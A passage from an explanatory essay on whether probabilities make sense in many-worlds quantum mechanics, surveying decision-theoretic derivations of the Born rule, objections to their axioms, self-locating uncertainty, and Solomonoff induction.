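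This also fails if the amplitudes differ. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, a heart would have weight 0.9 under one wiring and 0.1 under the other, so the state of the second display would change and the principle wouldn't apply.

For weights of 2/3 and 1/3, they split "up" in two and use three displays. The state has three parts, each with amplitude √(1/3), and the displays can be wired in two ways:

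| | First wiring | Second wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | up, diamond, club | up, heart, club |
| Part 2 | up, heart, spade | up, heart, club |
| Part 3 | down, heart, club | down, diamond, spade |

Taken alone, each display is in the same state under both wirings, so "down", the diamond and the spade each have the same credence under both. Under the second wiring, all three occur together on part 3, so their credences are equal. Under the first wiring, the diamond occurs only on part 1, the spade only on part 2 and "down" only on part 3. The three parts therefore have equal credences of 1/3, and "up", which covers parts 1 and 2, has 2/3. By the principle, "up" and "down" keep these credences when the extra displays are absent and nothing has split "up" in two.

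### The step they share

| | Deutsch and Wallace | Sebens and Carroll |
|---|---|---|
| When the agent asks | Before the measurement | After the split, before it looks |
| Why equal amplitudes count equally | Two bets lead to the same state | Two wirings leave each display in the same state |
| Why splitting "up" again changes nothing | Branching indifference | Epistemic Separability Principle |
| What the weights determine | Preferences between bets | Credences about the reading |

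Someone who counts branches can accept the equal case, because counting also treats the two branches equally. The disagreement begins when "up" splits again. Both derivations require this second split to make no difference, whether to the value of a bet or to a belief about the first detector. An agent who thinks the extra successor makes "up" more important or more probable will reject both derivations at this step.

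Sebens and Carroll admit that their principle isn't certain here. In its general form, it doesn't apply to changes in the environment that create more copies of the agent. If someone builds a copy of you on Neptune, giving any credence to being on Neptune must lower at least one of your other credences. But the second measurement in the quantum proof also creates more copies. They answer that the new copies can share the credence that "up" already had, so there is no contradiction. They call the derivation provisional, because the change in the number of copies might still matter.

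One attraction of the principle is that it treats copies on one branch differently from copies on separate branches. If we also assume that where or when a copy exists doesn't matter, the principle gives equal credence to exact duplicates on the same branch. Sebens and Carroll apply this to Sleeping Beauty. Suppose a quantum coin with equal weights decides whether Beauty wakes once or twice. Her two wakings on one branch and her single waking on the other are all equally probable, so each gets 1/3. If the branch with two wakings instead splits into equal halves, and she wakes only on Monday on one and only on Tuesday on the other, those wakings get 1/4 each and the single waking on the unsplit branch gets 1/2.

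### Can past readings change the weighting?

Jansson rejects state supervenience in *Everettian Quantum Mechanics and Physical Probability*. Wallace's short defence of the axiom is that two acts don't differ in any relevant way if they differ only in what they would do to states that aren't actual. Jansson points out that the axiom also requires agents in different starting states to rank their acts the same way whenever the acts lead to the same final states. But these agents may have seen different things in the past.

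Her example without branching is an agent, Cyra, who has watched 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands by chance. Cyra prefers to bet on heads if she saw 900 heads, and on tails if she saw 900 tails. The coin and the tossing method are identical in both cases, so the true chance of heads is the same. But Cyra doesn't know this chance, and it is reasonable for her to base her bets on her records.

An agent in a branching universe, whom Jansson calls Everley, knows the weight of every future branch. Everley doesn't yet know that decisions should use these weights, which the theorem is supposed to prove. So Everley may also use past readings to decide, and two Everleys with different records may rank the same final states differently. The axiom would be reasonable if Everley already had a fixed rule for weighting outcomes, but then the proof would assume part of its conclusion.

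In his longer defence, which he gave before Jansson wrote, Wallace argues that the agent should care only about where a series of splits leads, because the splits have no exact order or number. This doesn't answer Jansson, because she grants that Everley cares only about final states.

A better reply is that the two cases worked out above need only a weaker axiom, which says that two acts open to one agent are equally good if the agent knows they lead to exactly the same state. Jansson doesn't dispute this. Bets A and B are open to one agent with one set of records, and after the erasure they lead to exactly the same state. The comparisons between the three equal parts are also between acts open to one agent. Suppose Everley has seen 900 "ups" in 1,000 measurements with equal amplitudes, and so prefers to bet on "up". Everley then values the same final state more when it comes from a bet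 on "up" than from a bet on "down". That is much harder to defend than relying on records when one doesn't know a chance.

Everley's strange records should still affect an agent's beliefs. March, in *Is the Deutsch-Wallace Theorem Redundant?*, reads the theorem as a claim about conditional credence, namely that if many worlds is true and the quantum state is known, the credence in an outcome should equal its weight. An agent that sees 900 "ups" where it expected about 500 can keep this conditional credence and lower its credence in many worlds, but only if it wasn't completely certain of many worlds to begin with.

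### Must an agent care about weight?

Price (2008) makes a more general objection in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*. Decision theory is about how an agent should pursue its goals, whatever they are. In the many-worlds interpretation, all the branches are real, so an agent can have preferences about the whole collection. For example, it might want its successors to be equal, or want none of them to suffer for the benefit of the rest.

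Price illustrates this with a swimmer who has lost his right leg to a shark. A clinic offers to grow a mirror copy of his left leg and attach it. The swimmer then learns that the clinic makes a mirror copy of his whole body and takes the leg from the copy, who wakes up with no legs. Price finds the offer much less attractive once he knows this, and says it wouldn't help to hear that the legless copy will wake up on another branch with a very low weight.

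An agent that feels this way may decline the original bet, because one of its successors would lose $100 so that another could gain $20. Wallace replies that the theorem allows for this. The agent can treat the loss as worse than it looks in dollars, say as −300:

0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (−300) = 18 − 30 = −12

The agent now declines, and it still weights branches by squared amplitude. If the weight of "down" were 0.001, the bet would be worth about +19.7 and the agent would accept. A stricter agent would refuse however low the weight was, which violates continuity. This amounts to treating the loss as infinitely bad, which ordinary decision theory also has trouble with. Such an agent would struggle to do anything, because almost any act leads to a disaster on some branch of tiny weight.

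But some of Price's examples don't depend on an extreme loss. A parent can leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. Nobody gets less under the second option, but Price says many of us would think it worse because it is unjust. If the children were successors on seven branches, diachronic consistency would require the agent to choose the second option, since six successors would prefer it and the seventh wouldn't mind.

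The comparison with children is imperfect because the seventh child may find out about the others' extra money and resent it, whereas successors on different branches never meet. But an agent can care about fairness even when nobody will ever notice the unfairness, so the axiom rules out a preference that many people would find sensible. It is hard to call that preference irrational without assuming that only what happens within each branch matters.

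The philosopher David Albert attacks the claim that squared amplitude is the *only* rational weighting. Wallace reports his deliberately silly rival, the fatness rule, on which an agent multiplies each branch's weight by its own body mass there, because "there is more of him" on branches where he is fatter. Suppose the agent will be twice as heavy on "down" as on "up". The weights of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.9 and 0.2, which we divide by 1.1 so that they add up to one:

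(0.9 × 20 − 0.2 × 100) / 1.1 ≈ −1.8

Under the fatness rule, the agent would decline a bet that is worth +8 by the Born rule. Wallace replies that the fatness rule violates diachronic consistency, because the agent's preferences would conflict with those of its successors. The agent wants its winning successors to gain weight and its losing successors to diet, but the successors don't care about their weight, so the agent would have a reason to hire minders to force them. If an agent had such conflicts at every split, it could hardly carry out any plan.

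This is a good reply to the fatness rule, and it shows how much the theorem depends on diachronic consistency. It is less clear that rationality requires this axiom. In *One world versus many*, Kent (2009) imagines someone who wants the world to contain one version of himself who is a king and another who is a beggar. The beggar will try to become a king, but Kent sees nothing irrational in wanting variety now while knowing that some successors will resist it. He also points out that people's values change in ways they can't predict, so real agents satisfy the axiom only roughly and over short periods.

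### Weights that guide nothing

Kent's other objection is that a theory can contain weights that are irrelevant to choice. He describes universes that advanced beings run as simulations. When an inhabitant presses a red button, the beings delete that universe and start one successor for each number that a machine could print on a tape. In the simplest version, the successors have no weights. In another, the beings write a number in an inaccessible part of each successor's sky. These numbers add up to one, as probabilities do, but they have no effect on anything, so nobody has a reason to bet according to them.

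One could object that the numbers in the sky aren't like quantum weights, because an agent in that universe can ignore them and count its successors. Kent answers this with a further model, in which the inhabitants would like to value all their successors equally but don't know how many will see each outcome. They do know that the beings will write numbers in the skies, and that the numbers for any given outcome will have a fixed total however many successors share it. They can consistently use these totals as weights, and they have no other rule available if they want an outcome's importance not to depend on how many successors see it. Kent says that it still isn't a good rule, because the numbers have no significance.

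This is a serious problem for the argument that an agent should use weights because it can't count branches. But the model differs from quantum mechanics in two ways. First, the beings know how many successors they have made, so there is a correct count, even though the inhabitants can't find it out. On Wallace's view, quantum branches have no correct count. Second, a number in the sky does nothing, while the equations of quantum mechanics describe amplitudes, which determine, for example, how an atom behaves at two slits.

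Neither difference shows that the agent must care about weights, but the derivations show that it can end up following them without caring about them at the start. It will do so if it treats two branches alike whenever it could swap them without changing anything, and if it is indifferent to splits that leave everybody's prize the same. Kent's inhabitants can reject the second condition because they care how many successors they have. An agent in a quantum universe can reject it for that reason only if it has some number of successors in mind.

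Kent suggests that the agent could count its future states of mind instead of branches. The bet leaves one successor who remembers "up" and one who remembers "down", however finely the surroundings split, so describing the pointer in more detail doesn't change the count. But the successors will also remember the weather and what they had for lunch, so the agent has to decide which differences in memory make two successors distinct. It could easily end up with as many possible counts as before.

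Vagueness causes trouble for the theorem too. If branches have no exact boundaries, the total weight of "up" isn't exact either, so for some pairs of nearly equal bets there will be no fact about which is better. Yet the ordering axiom requires the agent to rank all its acts. Kent calls it a double standard to reject counting because branches are vague and then prove the Born rule in a model where they are exact. He is right that the theorem describes an idealised agent. But vagueness may make the weight of "up" uncertain by a minute fraction, which matters only when two bets are almost equally good. If the agent counts branches instead, vagueness leaves the probability of "up" almost completely open.

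Mandolesi had already checked the formal steps of Wallace's proof. In *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2018), he argues that problems with its concepts and axioms prevent it from showing that deciding by the Born rule is rational. One worry he discusses is circularity. Branches are separate when the interference between them is very small, and if "very small" means "too improbable to matter", the proof uses the Born rule to define the branches it starts from. A defender can reply that "small" only means that two quantum states are nearly the same, which can be defined without probability. But then the agent needs a reason to ignore small differences between states, and continuity has to provide it.

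Defenders of many worlds also say that critics ask too much of them. In a single-history theory, physicists assume that an agent's credence should match the chance of an outcome, though nobody has proved it. Price thinks this assumption needs no further justification, because he sees a probability as part of a map for making decisions under uncertainty. Kent suggests that a single-history theory could do without fundamental probability. It would treat the outcomes as a long list of unexplained data and predict that nobody can find a much shorter description of the list. If 99% of the tosses of a supposedly fair coin came up heads, a shorter description would exist and the theory would be wrong. Duhamel and Raymond-Robichaud (2011), in *Guildenstern and Rosencrantz in Quantumland*, reply that this substitute for probability has its own conceptual problems, and that Kent's worries about many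 worlds also apply to single-world theories.

### If the agent rejects a premise

An agent that drops one of the premises can choose in other ways. The table applies some of them to the original bet, which is worth +8 by the Born rule.

| Premise the agent rejects | What it may do instead | What happens to the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Branching indifference | Choose one level of detail and count successors | Worth −40 with one successor per reading, so it declines |
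| State supervenience | Weight the readings by how often it has seen them | Worth −16 if 30% of past readings were "down", so it declines |
| Diachronic consistency | Multiply weights by something its successors don't care about, such as body mass | Worth about −1.8 if it is twice as heavy on "down", so it declines |
| Continuity | Refuse any bet on which some successor loses | It declines, however low the weight of "down" |
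| Epistemic Separability Principle | Divide its belief equally among its copies after the split | Its credence in "down" is 1/2, and a bet at that moment is worth −40 |

One of Kent's imaginary agents settles the level of detail by picking the description of the branches she finds most beautiful. She knows this description has no special place in physics, but thinks it is as good a basis for choice as any other.

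If the agent rejects both diachronic consistency and continuity, it can also judge a bet by its median successor, the one at the midpoint of the total weight when successors are ranked by how well they do. In the original bet this successor wins $20, so the agent accepts, and it would still accept if the loss were a million dollars. Kent notes that this rule has a practical advantage. To calculate an average, the agent has to consider extreme outcomes of tiny weight. A branch with a weight of 10^-25 and a utility of -10^30 lowers the average by 100,000, but it hardly affects the median.

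The median rule can be inconsistent when choices come one after another. Suppose someone offers the agent money for every second it stands in dangerous radiation. For any single second, the branches where it dies have little weight, so the median successor survives with the money and the agent accepts. Over an hour, those branches may add up to more than half the total weight, and the agent would then refuse the same offer for the whole hour. Its decision therefore depends on whether it treats the hour as one choice or as 3,600.

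If an agent rejects a premise of one derivation, the other derivation can still apply to it. An agent that rejects the Epistemic Separability Principle may believe after the split that "down" has a probability of 1/2, but if it accepts Wallace's axioms, it must still bet before the split as though the probability were 0.1. It can avoid both results for the same reason only by holding that a further split matters even when nobody's prize changes. It then has to say how many successors the split creates.

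## Does the agent have one future timeline of its own?

One-timeline reasoning treats the agent as someone who will end up on one timeline and doesn't know which. But an agent who believes in many worlds knows before the detector bet that one of its successors will see "up" and another will see "down", and it knows their weights. If it has nothing else to find out, it is unclear what a probability of 0.9 refers to. Defenders of many worlds disagree about whether the agent is ignorant of anything at this point. One-timeline reasoning may describe the agent's situation correctly if it is, but is at best a convenient way to get the right number if it isn't.

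### Worlds that were always separate

*Objective Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (Wilson 2013) makes the strongest case that the agent has one timeline of its own. Wilson pictures the "up" world and the "down" world as two parallel roads that look exactly alike until the measurement and differ afterwards. Each has had its own agent, technician and detector from the beginning. The usual picture is instead a single road that forks, with one past and one agent before the fork. Philosophers say that worlds overlap if they share a past, and diverge if their pasts match but are separate.

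If worlds diverge, an agent in an "up" world will see only "up". It can't know this in advance, because its world and the "down" worlds match perfectly until the measurement. Even knowing the complete quantum state doesn't help, since the state describes all the worlds and doesn't specify which one the agent is in.

Wilson combines divergence with three other claims and calls the combined view indexicalism, after words like "here" and "I", whose reference depends on who is speaking. The first claim is that each world is a complete way things could have gone, and the worlds are alternatives to one another. The second is that "actual" works like "here", so each agent's actual world is the one it lives in. The third is that a statement such as "the detector will show up" corresponds to the set of worlds in which the detector shows up. The probability of the statement is then the probability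 that the agent's own world belongs to that set.

This gives the 0.9 something to measure. The quantum state and the equations guarantee that "up" and "down" each occur somewhere, so both claims have a probability of 1. If worlds overlapped, the agent would be part of both an "up" world and a "down" world before the measurement, and "I will see up" would look as certain as "I will see down". On Wilson's view, only one of these is true of the agent. An all-knowing agent would know which, but so would an all-knowing agent in a universe where the quantum state collapses at random.

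If Wilson is right, one-timeline reasoning is correct about the agent's uncertainty. Branching indifference, which Wilson uses indexicalism to defend, also becomes easier to accept. A further split of "up" only divides the "up" worlds into finer groups and gives the agent no extra successors, just as a forecaster might divide "rain" into "light rain" and "heavy rain". But the other worlds are still real, and some contain people who lose $100.

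Wilson accepts the obvious worry that nothing in the physics favours separate worlds over splitting ones. In the mathematics, a world is a sequence of events, and an operator stands for each event, such as "the pointer is at up". The operator can stand for a particular event, which two worlds may share, or for a type of event, which may happen separately in each. The equations are the same either way, so Wilson chooses the reading that gives the more useful and coherent theory. Saunders, who worked out the mathematics of separate worlds, argues similarly in *Chance in the Everett interpretation* (2016) that such choices should help us understand a theory rather than get in the way.

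Wilson suspects that critics have relied on an unstated assumption that each solution of a theory's equations describes exactly one possible world. Anyone who assumes this has to reject the philosopher David Lewis's view that all possible worlds are real, before hearing any argument for it.

In *Probability of self-location in the framework of the many-worlds interpretation* (2025), Vaidman argues against the reading that gives the agent a single future. He holds that an agent is a pattern in the quantum state, and that there is only one such pattern before the measurement. A driver on a stretch of road shared by two routes can ask which route she will follow, because she will follow only one. But when a photon meets a half-silvered mirror, there is no fact about which way it will go, because it goes both ways. Vaidman says that giving the agent a single future would require adding something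 to the quantum state, such as the definite particle positions of pilot-wave theories.

Wilson would answer that counting one pattern as one agent is also an interpretation. This seems fair, but it leaves usefulness as the only reason to prefer separate worlds. Two agents could agree about every equation and observation and still disagree about whether they each have one future. Usefulness is a weak basis for a decision that depends heavily on whether the agent has one future.

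Wallace once tried to show that the agent is uncertain before a split, but later decided that probability doesn't require uncertainty and that intuitions to the contrary prove nothing. Wilson replies that intuitions usually mislead us when we extend them to unfamiliar things. For example, people wrongly expect that swapping two electrons makes a new arrangement, because swapping two cups of tea does. But if many worlds is true, the chances in long-range weather forecasts have always been branch weights, so chance is familiar. And it would be very odd to be certain that it will rain a year from today while believing there is a real chance that it won't.

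### Caring about every successor

In *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, Greaves (2003) accepts that an agent facing a split isn't uncertain and argues that the agent can make decisions without uncertainty.

She criticizes an argument by Saunders about an observer, Alice, who is about to make a measurement. Alice could expect to become nobody, both of her successors, or exactly one of them. Saunders finds the first option implausible because having two successors is very different from dying. He rejects the second because nobody will see "up" and "down" together. He concludes that Alice should expect to become one of her successors without knowing which.

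Greaves replies that Alice should be certain that she will see "up" and also certain that she will see "down", although no successor will see both. To be uncertain, Alice would need to be ignorant of some fact, and there is no fact about what her only successor will see, because she will have more than one. Greaves compares asking what that successor will see to asking exactly where an electron is when quantum mechanics gives it no exact position. Both are bad questions, and nobody should feel uncertain about their answers.

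Greaves follows the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that what matters in survival is the existence of future people with the right mental and causal connections to oneself. Alice's successors all have these connections, so she has the ordinary reason to care about each of them, with their weights determining how much. She can then choose by applying decision theory to her many actual successors in the way it is usually applied to many possible ones.

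For example, Alice may sign a form before the measurement. If she does, her "up" successor has to eat olives, which she hates, and her "down" successor gets chocolate. If she doesn't, nobody gets anything. Let olives be worth −1, nothing 0 and chocolate +1, and let "down" have a weight of 0.6. Signing is then worth

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = +0.2

so she should sign. On Greaves's view, this is because Alice cares more about the successor who gets chocolate, and it has nothing to do with how likely chocolate is.

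The calculation for the detector bet is also unchanged and gives +8. One-timeline reasoning therefore recommends the right act, but it mistakes a share of the agent's concern for a measure of its ignorance. The difference matters if the agent wants something that no single successor can have. An agent with several actual successors might well ask, as Price does, whether an act is fair to all of them, while an agent who expects one future and doesn't know which has little reason to ask this about its possible futures.

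Giving up uncertainty also weakens the case for weighting branches by squared amplitude. Deutsch's original proof assumes that the agent doesn't care how the technician measures the particle, provided the quantum state and the prizes are the same. If only one reading will occur, this is hard to dispute. But suppose one device leaves a single "up" successor and another leaves nine. An agent that cares about its successors might care which device the technician uses. Greaves thinks the agent can't act on the number of successors, since there is no definite number, but she grants that the assumption no longer looks obvious. She ends by taking it as a basic principle that one should care about successors in proportion to squared amplitude. The proof then shows that this principle is coherent, but won't persuade someone who doubts the principle.

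### Uncertain only after the split

The agent may instead become uncertain after the split, before it learns the result. Vaidman has defended this idea for decades, but he thinks it requires stricter conditions than many of his allies believe.

Vaidman borrows a story from David Albert. Captain Kirk steps into a faulty transporter, which puts two Kirks on the planet below, one in a blue outfit and one in green. Both have their eyes closed, and each can wonder which Kirk he is. It seems natural for each to give "blue" a probability of 1/2. To turn this into a fair bet, Vaidman lets each Kirk choose the winning colour in secret, which makes 50 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if he is wearing that colour. If the ticket always paid on blue, a stranger who can see the outfits could offer it only to the Kirk in green.

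Now suppose that there is one landing place and a quantum measurement sets the colour of the outfit. Vaidman says that there is only one Kirk until he opens his eyes, wearing an outfit in a superposition of blue and green. Many molecules in his brain may already differ between the branches, but the parts responsible for his awareness don't. If the measurement also sends Kirk to the left in green or to the right in blue, there are two Kirks in different places, and each can ask where he is. The same is true in Vaidman's sleeping-pill case, where the agent wakes up in room A or room B. Vaidman therefore disagrees with Sebens and Carroll, who hold that the agent splits as soon as anything does.

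On this view, one-timeline reasoning describes the agent correctly only during a short window, and only if the result has already moved the agent somewhere without its knowledge. The detector bet has no such window, because the agent must accept or decline before the measurement. For that choice, Vaidman relies instead on the agent caring about its successors in proportion to their weights. He also points out that if blindfolding observers changed the statistics of their experiments, people could send signals faster than light.

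One could try to use the agent's later uncertainty to justify its earlier choice. Greaves discusses a principle that if a strategy will be rational for the agent later, it is also rational now, provided the agent learns nothing relevant in between. She thinks this argument works but doesn't give the real reason for the choice. In her view, Alice signs the form because she cares more about the successor with the chocolate, not because her successors will be briefly disoriented.

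### Can an agent be on a branch and not know which?

Gao (2026) argues in *Can Self-Locating Uncertainty Exist in a Branching Universe?* that nobody can be uncertain in this way, even in Vaidman's window. The argument starts from two conditions. An agent is on a particular branch only if its physical state encodes the result, and it is uncertain which branch it is on only if its beliefs do not depend on the result.

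Gao concludes that the agent must have two parts, a memory that holds the result and a decision-making part that can't read it. The memory is on a branch, but it has no beliefs and so can't be uncertain. The decision-making part has beliefs, but it is in the same state on every branch, so there is no fact about which branch it is on. Combining the two parts doesn't solve the problem, because the agent learns the result if they communicate, and Gao says they aren't a single agent if they don't.

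Gao applies the same reasoning to the sleeping-pill case, where the room can take the place of the memory. On this reasoning, the sleeper and the room together contain the result, so together they can't be uncertain about it, while the sleeper alone isn't on any branch.

But Gao's own definition places an agent on the "up" branch if its state either includes a record of "up" or is appropriately correlated with that result. The sleeper in room A meets the second condition, because its body is in room A only where the reading was "up". Gao also accepts that a speaker's position in space makes "I am here" true. The two sleepers are in different positions, so there is a fact about which one each of them is, though neither knows it.

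The argument would also rule out ordinary ignorance of where one is. Imagine that kidnappers lock someone in one of two identical cellars, with a phone in her pocket that records her position but that she can't unlock. She and the phone together contain the answer, but she doesn't know it. And she is still in one of the cellars if we leave out the phone. Gao says that ordinary cases of inaccessible information are different because the information doesn't settle where the agent is, but the phone's record does settle it. Gao also rejects Sleeping Beauty as a precedent, saying that the Monday and Tuesday wakings aren't both actual, but they are both actual if the coin lands tails.

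The argument works better when the result hasn't moved the agent. The agent's awareness is then in the same state and the same place on both branches, and it is hard to see what would make the agent one observer rather than the other. Gao and Vaidman agree here. This is a problem for Sebens and Carroll's derivation, which needs two observers at exactly this stage.

In *Objective Probability and the Mind-Body Relation* (2017), Paul Tappenden proposes that bodies with the same experiences share one mind. If so, Gao's conclusion would also hold for the sleepers, because a mind in both rooms can't wonder which room it is in. But most people would say that two sleepers in two rooms are two people, even if they are having the same dream.

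### A jar of marbles and nobody to draw one

Emily Adlam and Jacob Barandes think all these accounts miss a more basic problem. In *Against Many Worlds*, they imagine a jar of 100 marbles, 43 of them red. The *fraction* of red marbles is 43%, but nothing yet has a *probability* of 43%. If someone draws a marble from a well-mixed jar without looking, the probability that it will be red is 43%, but that probability would be different if the person preferred red. In the many-worlds picture, every branch occurs and nothing draws one of them, so on their view the weights are only fractions.

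They make the same point about symmetry. A dartboard looks the same however one rotates it, but we can infer from this where darts will land only if people throw in a way that favours no direction. Many worlds has an equivalent of the board but not of the thrower. If this is right, it undermines the proofs that start from equal amplitudes, because swapping "up" and "down" is then a symmetry only of the board, which doesn't show that the two outcomes are equally likely.

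Their paper argues that a law like the Born rule must be a basic postulate, follow from other principles, or generalise what people have observed, and that the many-worlds interpretation rules out all three.

If the rule were a postulate, it would have to assign probabilities to branches. But branches emerge through decoherence and aren't among the theory's basic ingredients, so the theory can't include a separate law about them. Similarly, a physicist who has derived chairs from a theory of atoms can't then add a law that all chairs are yellow.

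Adlam and Barandes argue that no valid argument leads to probabilities unless its premises already contain some, and that proofs from rational choice are no exception. Suppose a sceptic asks why she should be rational in the way that Wallace's axioms require. The usual answer is that she will probably do better, but the proof hasn't yet established what "probably" means. On some branches, people who persistently do the opposite of what good sense recommends thrive. They call these people Costanza agents, after a character in *Seinfeld*. Nor is an agent who ignores the Born rule certain to lose money to a clever bookmaker, because on some branches the bookmaker inexplicably fails to take the bets.

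Generalising from observation requires the future to resemble the past in some respect. If there is only one history, the future may or may not resemble the past. If there are many worlds, every possible sequence of readings follows what the agent has already seen, and Adlam and Barandes argue that no principle about what observers will see later is then true. A further problem is whether observations can support many worlds at all.

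The jar example threatens Wilson's view less than Greaves's or Vaidman's. On Wilson's view there is a fact about which world is the agent's own, even though nothing selected it, so a probability can be about that fact. Adlam and Barandes would still ask where the numbers come from. They accept that their reasoning also applies to anthropic arguments and the simulation hypothesis, and they doubt that anyone can derive compelling probabilities there either. Anyone who thinks the Sleeping Beauty problem has a right answer, whether 1/2 or 1/3, has a reason to doubt that probability always needs a selection.

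### One record for each successor

In *Does Probability Require a Single History?*, Baxter (2026) defends the first of these routes, on which the Born rule is a postulate. Baxter starts with three claims: that an "up" record exists, that the observer's own record is "up", and that the earlier observer's future record would be "up". If the state collapses to "up", all three are true. In many worlds, they need not all be true together, because records of both readings exist but each later observer has exactly one.

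Baxter builds the probability on this second fact. The possible outcomes, in the mathematical sense, are the later observers, and a variable X gives the record that each one has:

X(observer who sees "up") = "up"

X(observer who sees "down") = "down"

A postulate then sets the probability that X is "up" to 0.9. That probability is about which record a later observer has, so it doesn't conflict with the certainty that both records exist.

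An analogy with cards is meant to make this seem less strange. A dealer shuffles four aces and deals one to each of four players. Someone is certain to get the ace of spades, but each player has only a 1/4 chance of getting it.

This answers several of the objections. Baxter agrees that weights aren't automatically probabilities, and says this is why the theory needs a postulate. Selecting one result wouldn't provide the probabilities either, since a random process can follow any odds, and collapse theories also postulate the Born rule. In the yellow chair example, a new law about a chair's colour could contradict the physics, because the colour already depends on the chair's atoms. The weight of "up" also depends on the quantum state, but the postulate only interprets that weight.

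The complaint that well-behaved branches are rare holds only if every sequence counts equally, which contradicts the postulate. When the technician measures ten particles, sequences with nine or more "ups" make up only about 1% of the total but carry 74% of the weight.

Baxter shows that someone can state a consistent probability law without a single history, but it is less clear that the agent is uncertain of anything. The card player was a separate person before the deal, and she doesn't know which ace she will get. The agent already knows that X is "up" for one successor and "down" for another, and Baxter treats both as continuations of the same agent. Greaves would say that the agent has nothing left to learn. Baxter concedes that "I will record up with probability 0.9" suggests a single future, and proposes a new pronoun, "we-I", for an agent with several. *Everettian theory as pure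 wave mechanics plus a no-collapse probability postulate* (2019) had already combined a probability postulate of this kind with one subject who has many futures.

Baxter defends probability in many worlds well but gives little support to one-timeline reasoning, because no successor's future is the agent's only one. Baxter also offers no theory of rational choice, so an agent who asks why it should bet according to X still needs a principle that connects probabilities with decisions, as it would in a single history.

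In a follow-up, *The Future-Record Model of Everettian Probability* (2026), Baxter drops the requirement that somebody has the record. If the technician leaves the detector running in an empty laboratory, "up" still has a probability of 0.9. The probability doesn't depend on how many observers there are, so if "down" leaves a thousand observers and "up" leaves one, "down" still has a probability of 0.1. An agent would need a separate rule, such as the self-sampling or self-indication assumption, to work out which of those observers it is likely to be.

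### Getting the number from something other than ignorance

Most of these accounts so far depend on finding something the agent doesn't know. In *Everettian chance in no uncertain terms*, Steeger and Read (2026) argue that ignorance couldn't determine the probabilities even if there were only one history.

Their example is a factory that makes cubic boxes with sides between 4 and 5 cm. If you know nothing else and treat every side length as equally likely, your best estimate of the side is 4.5 cm, which would make each face 20.25 cm². If you instead treat every face area from 16 to 25 cm² as equally likely, your best estimate of the area is 20.5 cm². The two assumptions are inconsistent, and you know nothing that favors either one.

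It would help to know how the factory works. Suppose a machine cuts one rod and copies it for the other edges. Cutting a moment later would change the length of each rod, with lengths past 5 cm wrapping round to 4 cm, but it wouldn't change how often each range of lengths turns up. Then equal ranges of length are equally likely, and the probabilities for areas follow from those for lengths.

Steeger and Read turn this into the principle that the chance of an outcome in an isolated system depends only on that system's state and doesn't change under transformations that preserve the relative frequencies. Decoherence isolates branches from one another. If "up" and "down" have equal amplitudes, swapping them leaves everything relevant the same, so each has a chance of 1/2. Wallace could use this argument without the step in which successors erase their records. That step is awkward because, as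 Mandolesi pointed out, no single quantum process can turn two completely distinct states into the same state.

Steeger and Read also reply to the charge that such proofs are circular. They argue that treating branches as isolated requires only chances of 0 and 1, not the values in between. The proof therefore assumes less, but this won't satisfy Adlam and Barandes, who object to assigning probabilities where nothing selects an outcome. The branching universe has nothing like the box factory's machine, which cuts each rod to one length. It is also unclear which relative frequencies the principle refers to, since they differ between branches.

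If Steeger and Read are right, an agent can use 0.9 in the detector bet without first deciding whether it has one future. But an agent that cares how the money is distributed between branches does have to decide. On Wilson's view, the person who loses $100 when the agent wins was always somebody else, in another world. On Greaves's view, that person is one of the agent's successors, and the agent has agreed to the loss on that successor's behalf.

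## What probabilities can an agent use when it does not know the laws behind the timelines?

The weights in the detector bet came from a quantum state that the agent knew. Now suppose the agent has never heard of quantum mechanics. It has a list of past readings but does not know whether they come from chance, a hidden mechanism or a universe that splits. It still has to decide whether to bet on the next reading.

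In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff published a general method for assigning probabilities when the laws are unknown. It requires only the agent's record and a computer, not a list of timelines.

### Every program that fits the record

The agent writes its record as a string of bits, with 1 for "up" and 0 for "down". It then imagines a universal computer, which can run any program that any other computer can run, and feeds it a program made by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A particular 10-bit program comes up with probability 2^−10, or 1/1,024. In Solomonoff induction, the probability of a record is the probability that the computer's output begins with it. To work this out, one adds up 2^−L for every program that reproduces the record, where L is the program's length in bits. (No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the total from exceeding 1.)

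To predict the next reading, the agent looks at what the surviving programs print next. Suppose three programs have reproduced the record so far. The 10-bit program prints "up" next, and the 12-bit and 13-bit programs print "down". Their weights are in the ratio 8 to 2 to 1, so the probability of "up" is 8/11, or about 0.73. In the full calculation infinitely many programs survive, but the shortest ones have most of the total weight.

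Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, derives the preference for short programs from the assumption that all programs up to some enormous length are equally likely. A program that stops reading after 10 bits does the same thing whatever bits follow, so a huge number of long programs are copies of it. A program that stops after 20 bits has 1/1,024 as many copies. Simple laws get more weight because more programs implement them.

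But it is unclear why an agent should regard its world as a random draw from all programs. A more modest argument starts from the fact that there are infinitely many programs, so any probabilities that add up to 1 must eventually become tiny for long ones. This doesn't lead to 2^−L, because an agent could still prefer longer programs up to any finite length.

The method's success at prediction is a better reason to use it. Suppose the readings follow a probabilistic law that a computer can calculate, and a program for the law takes K bits. That program is one of those in the sum, so the method gives every record, however long, at least roughly 2^−K times the probability that the law gives it. McQueen and Müller (2026) state in *Realism about the external world* that the method's predictions therefore approach those of the true law as the record grows. If the technician keeps sending in particles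 with a weight of 0.9 for "up", the agent's probability for "up" will approach 0.9, even though the agent knows nothing about amplitudes.

### Finding one record among many

Solomonoff induction predicts a single record. A program that calculates the whole quantum state describes all possible records at once, so its output doesn't begin with the agent's record.

Some critics of many worlds conclude that the method rules out the interpretation. A collapse program prints the agent's readings in the order the agent sees them, while a many-worlds program prints the readings from every branch. These critics argue that if a program only had to include the agent's record somewhere in its output, a program that prints the digits of pi would probably explain any record.

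Hutter gives an exact version of this problem. A very short program can write the whole numbers in binary, starting 1, 10, 11, 100, 101, and its output will contain every finite record. But an agent can't use the program to predict anything without knowing its own position in the output, and stating that position takes about as many bits as stating the record. Hutter therefore judges a theory by the combined length of two programs, one that generates the universe and one that finds the observer's record in it.

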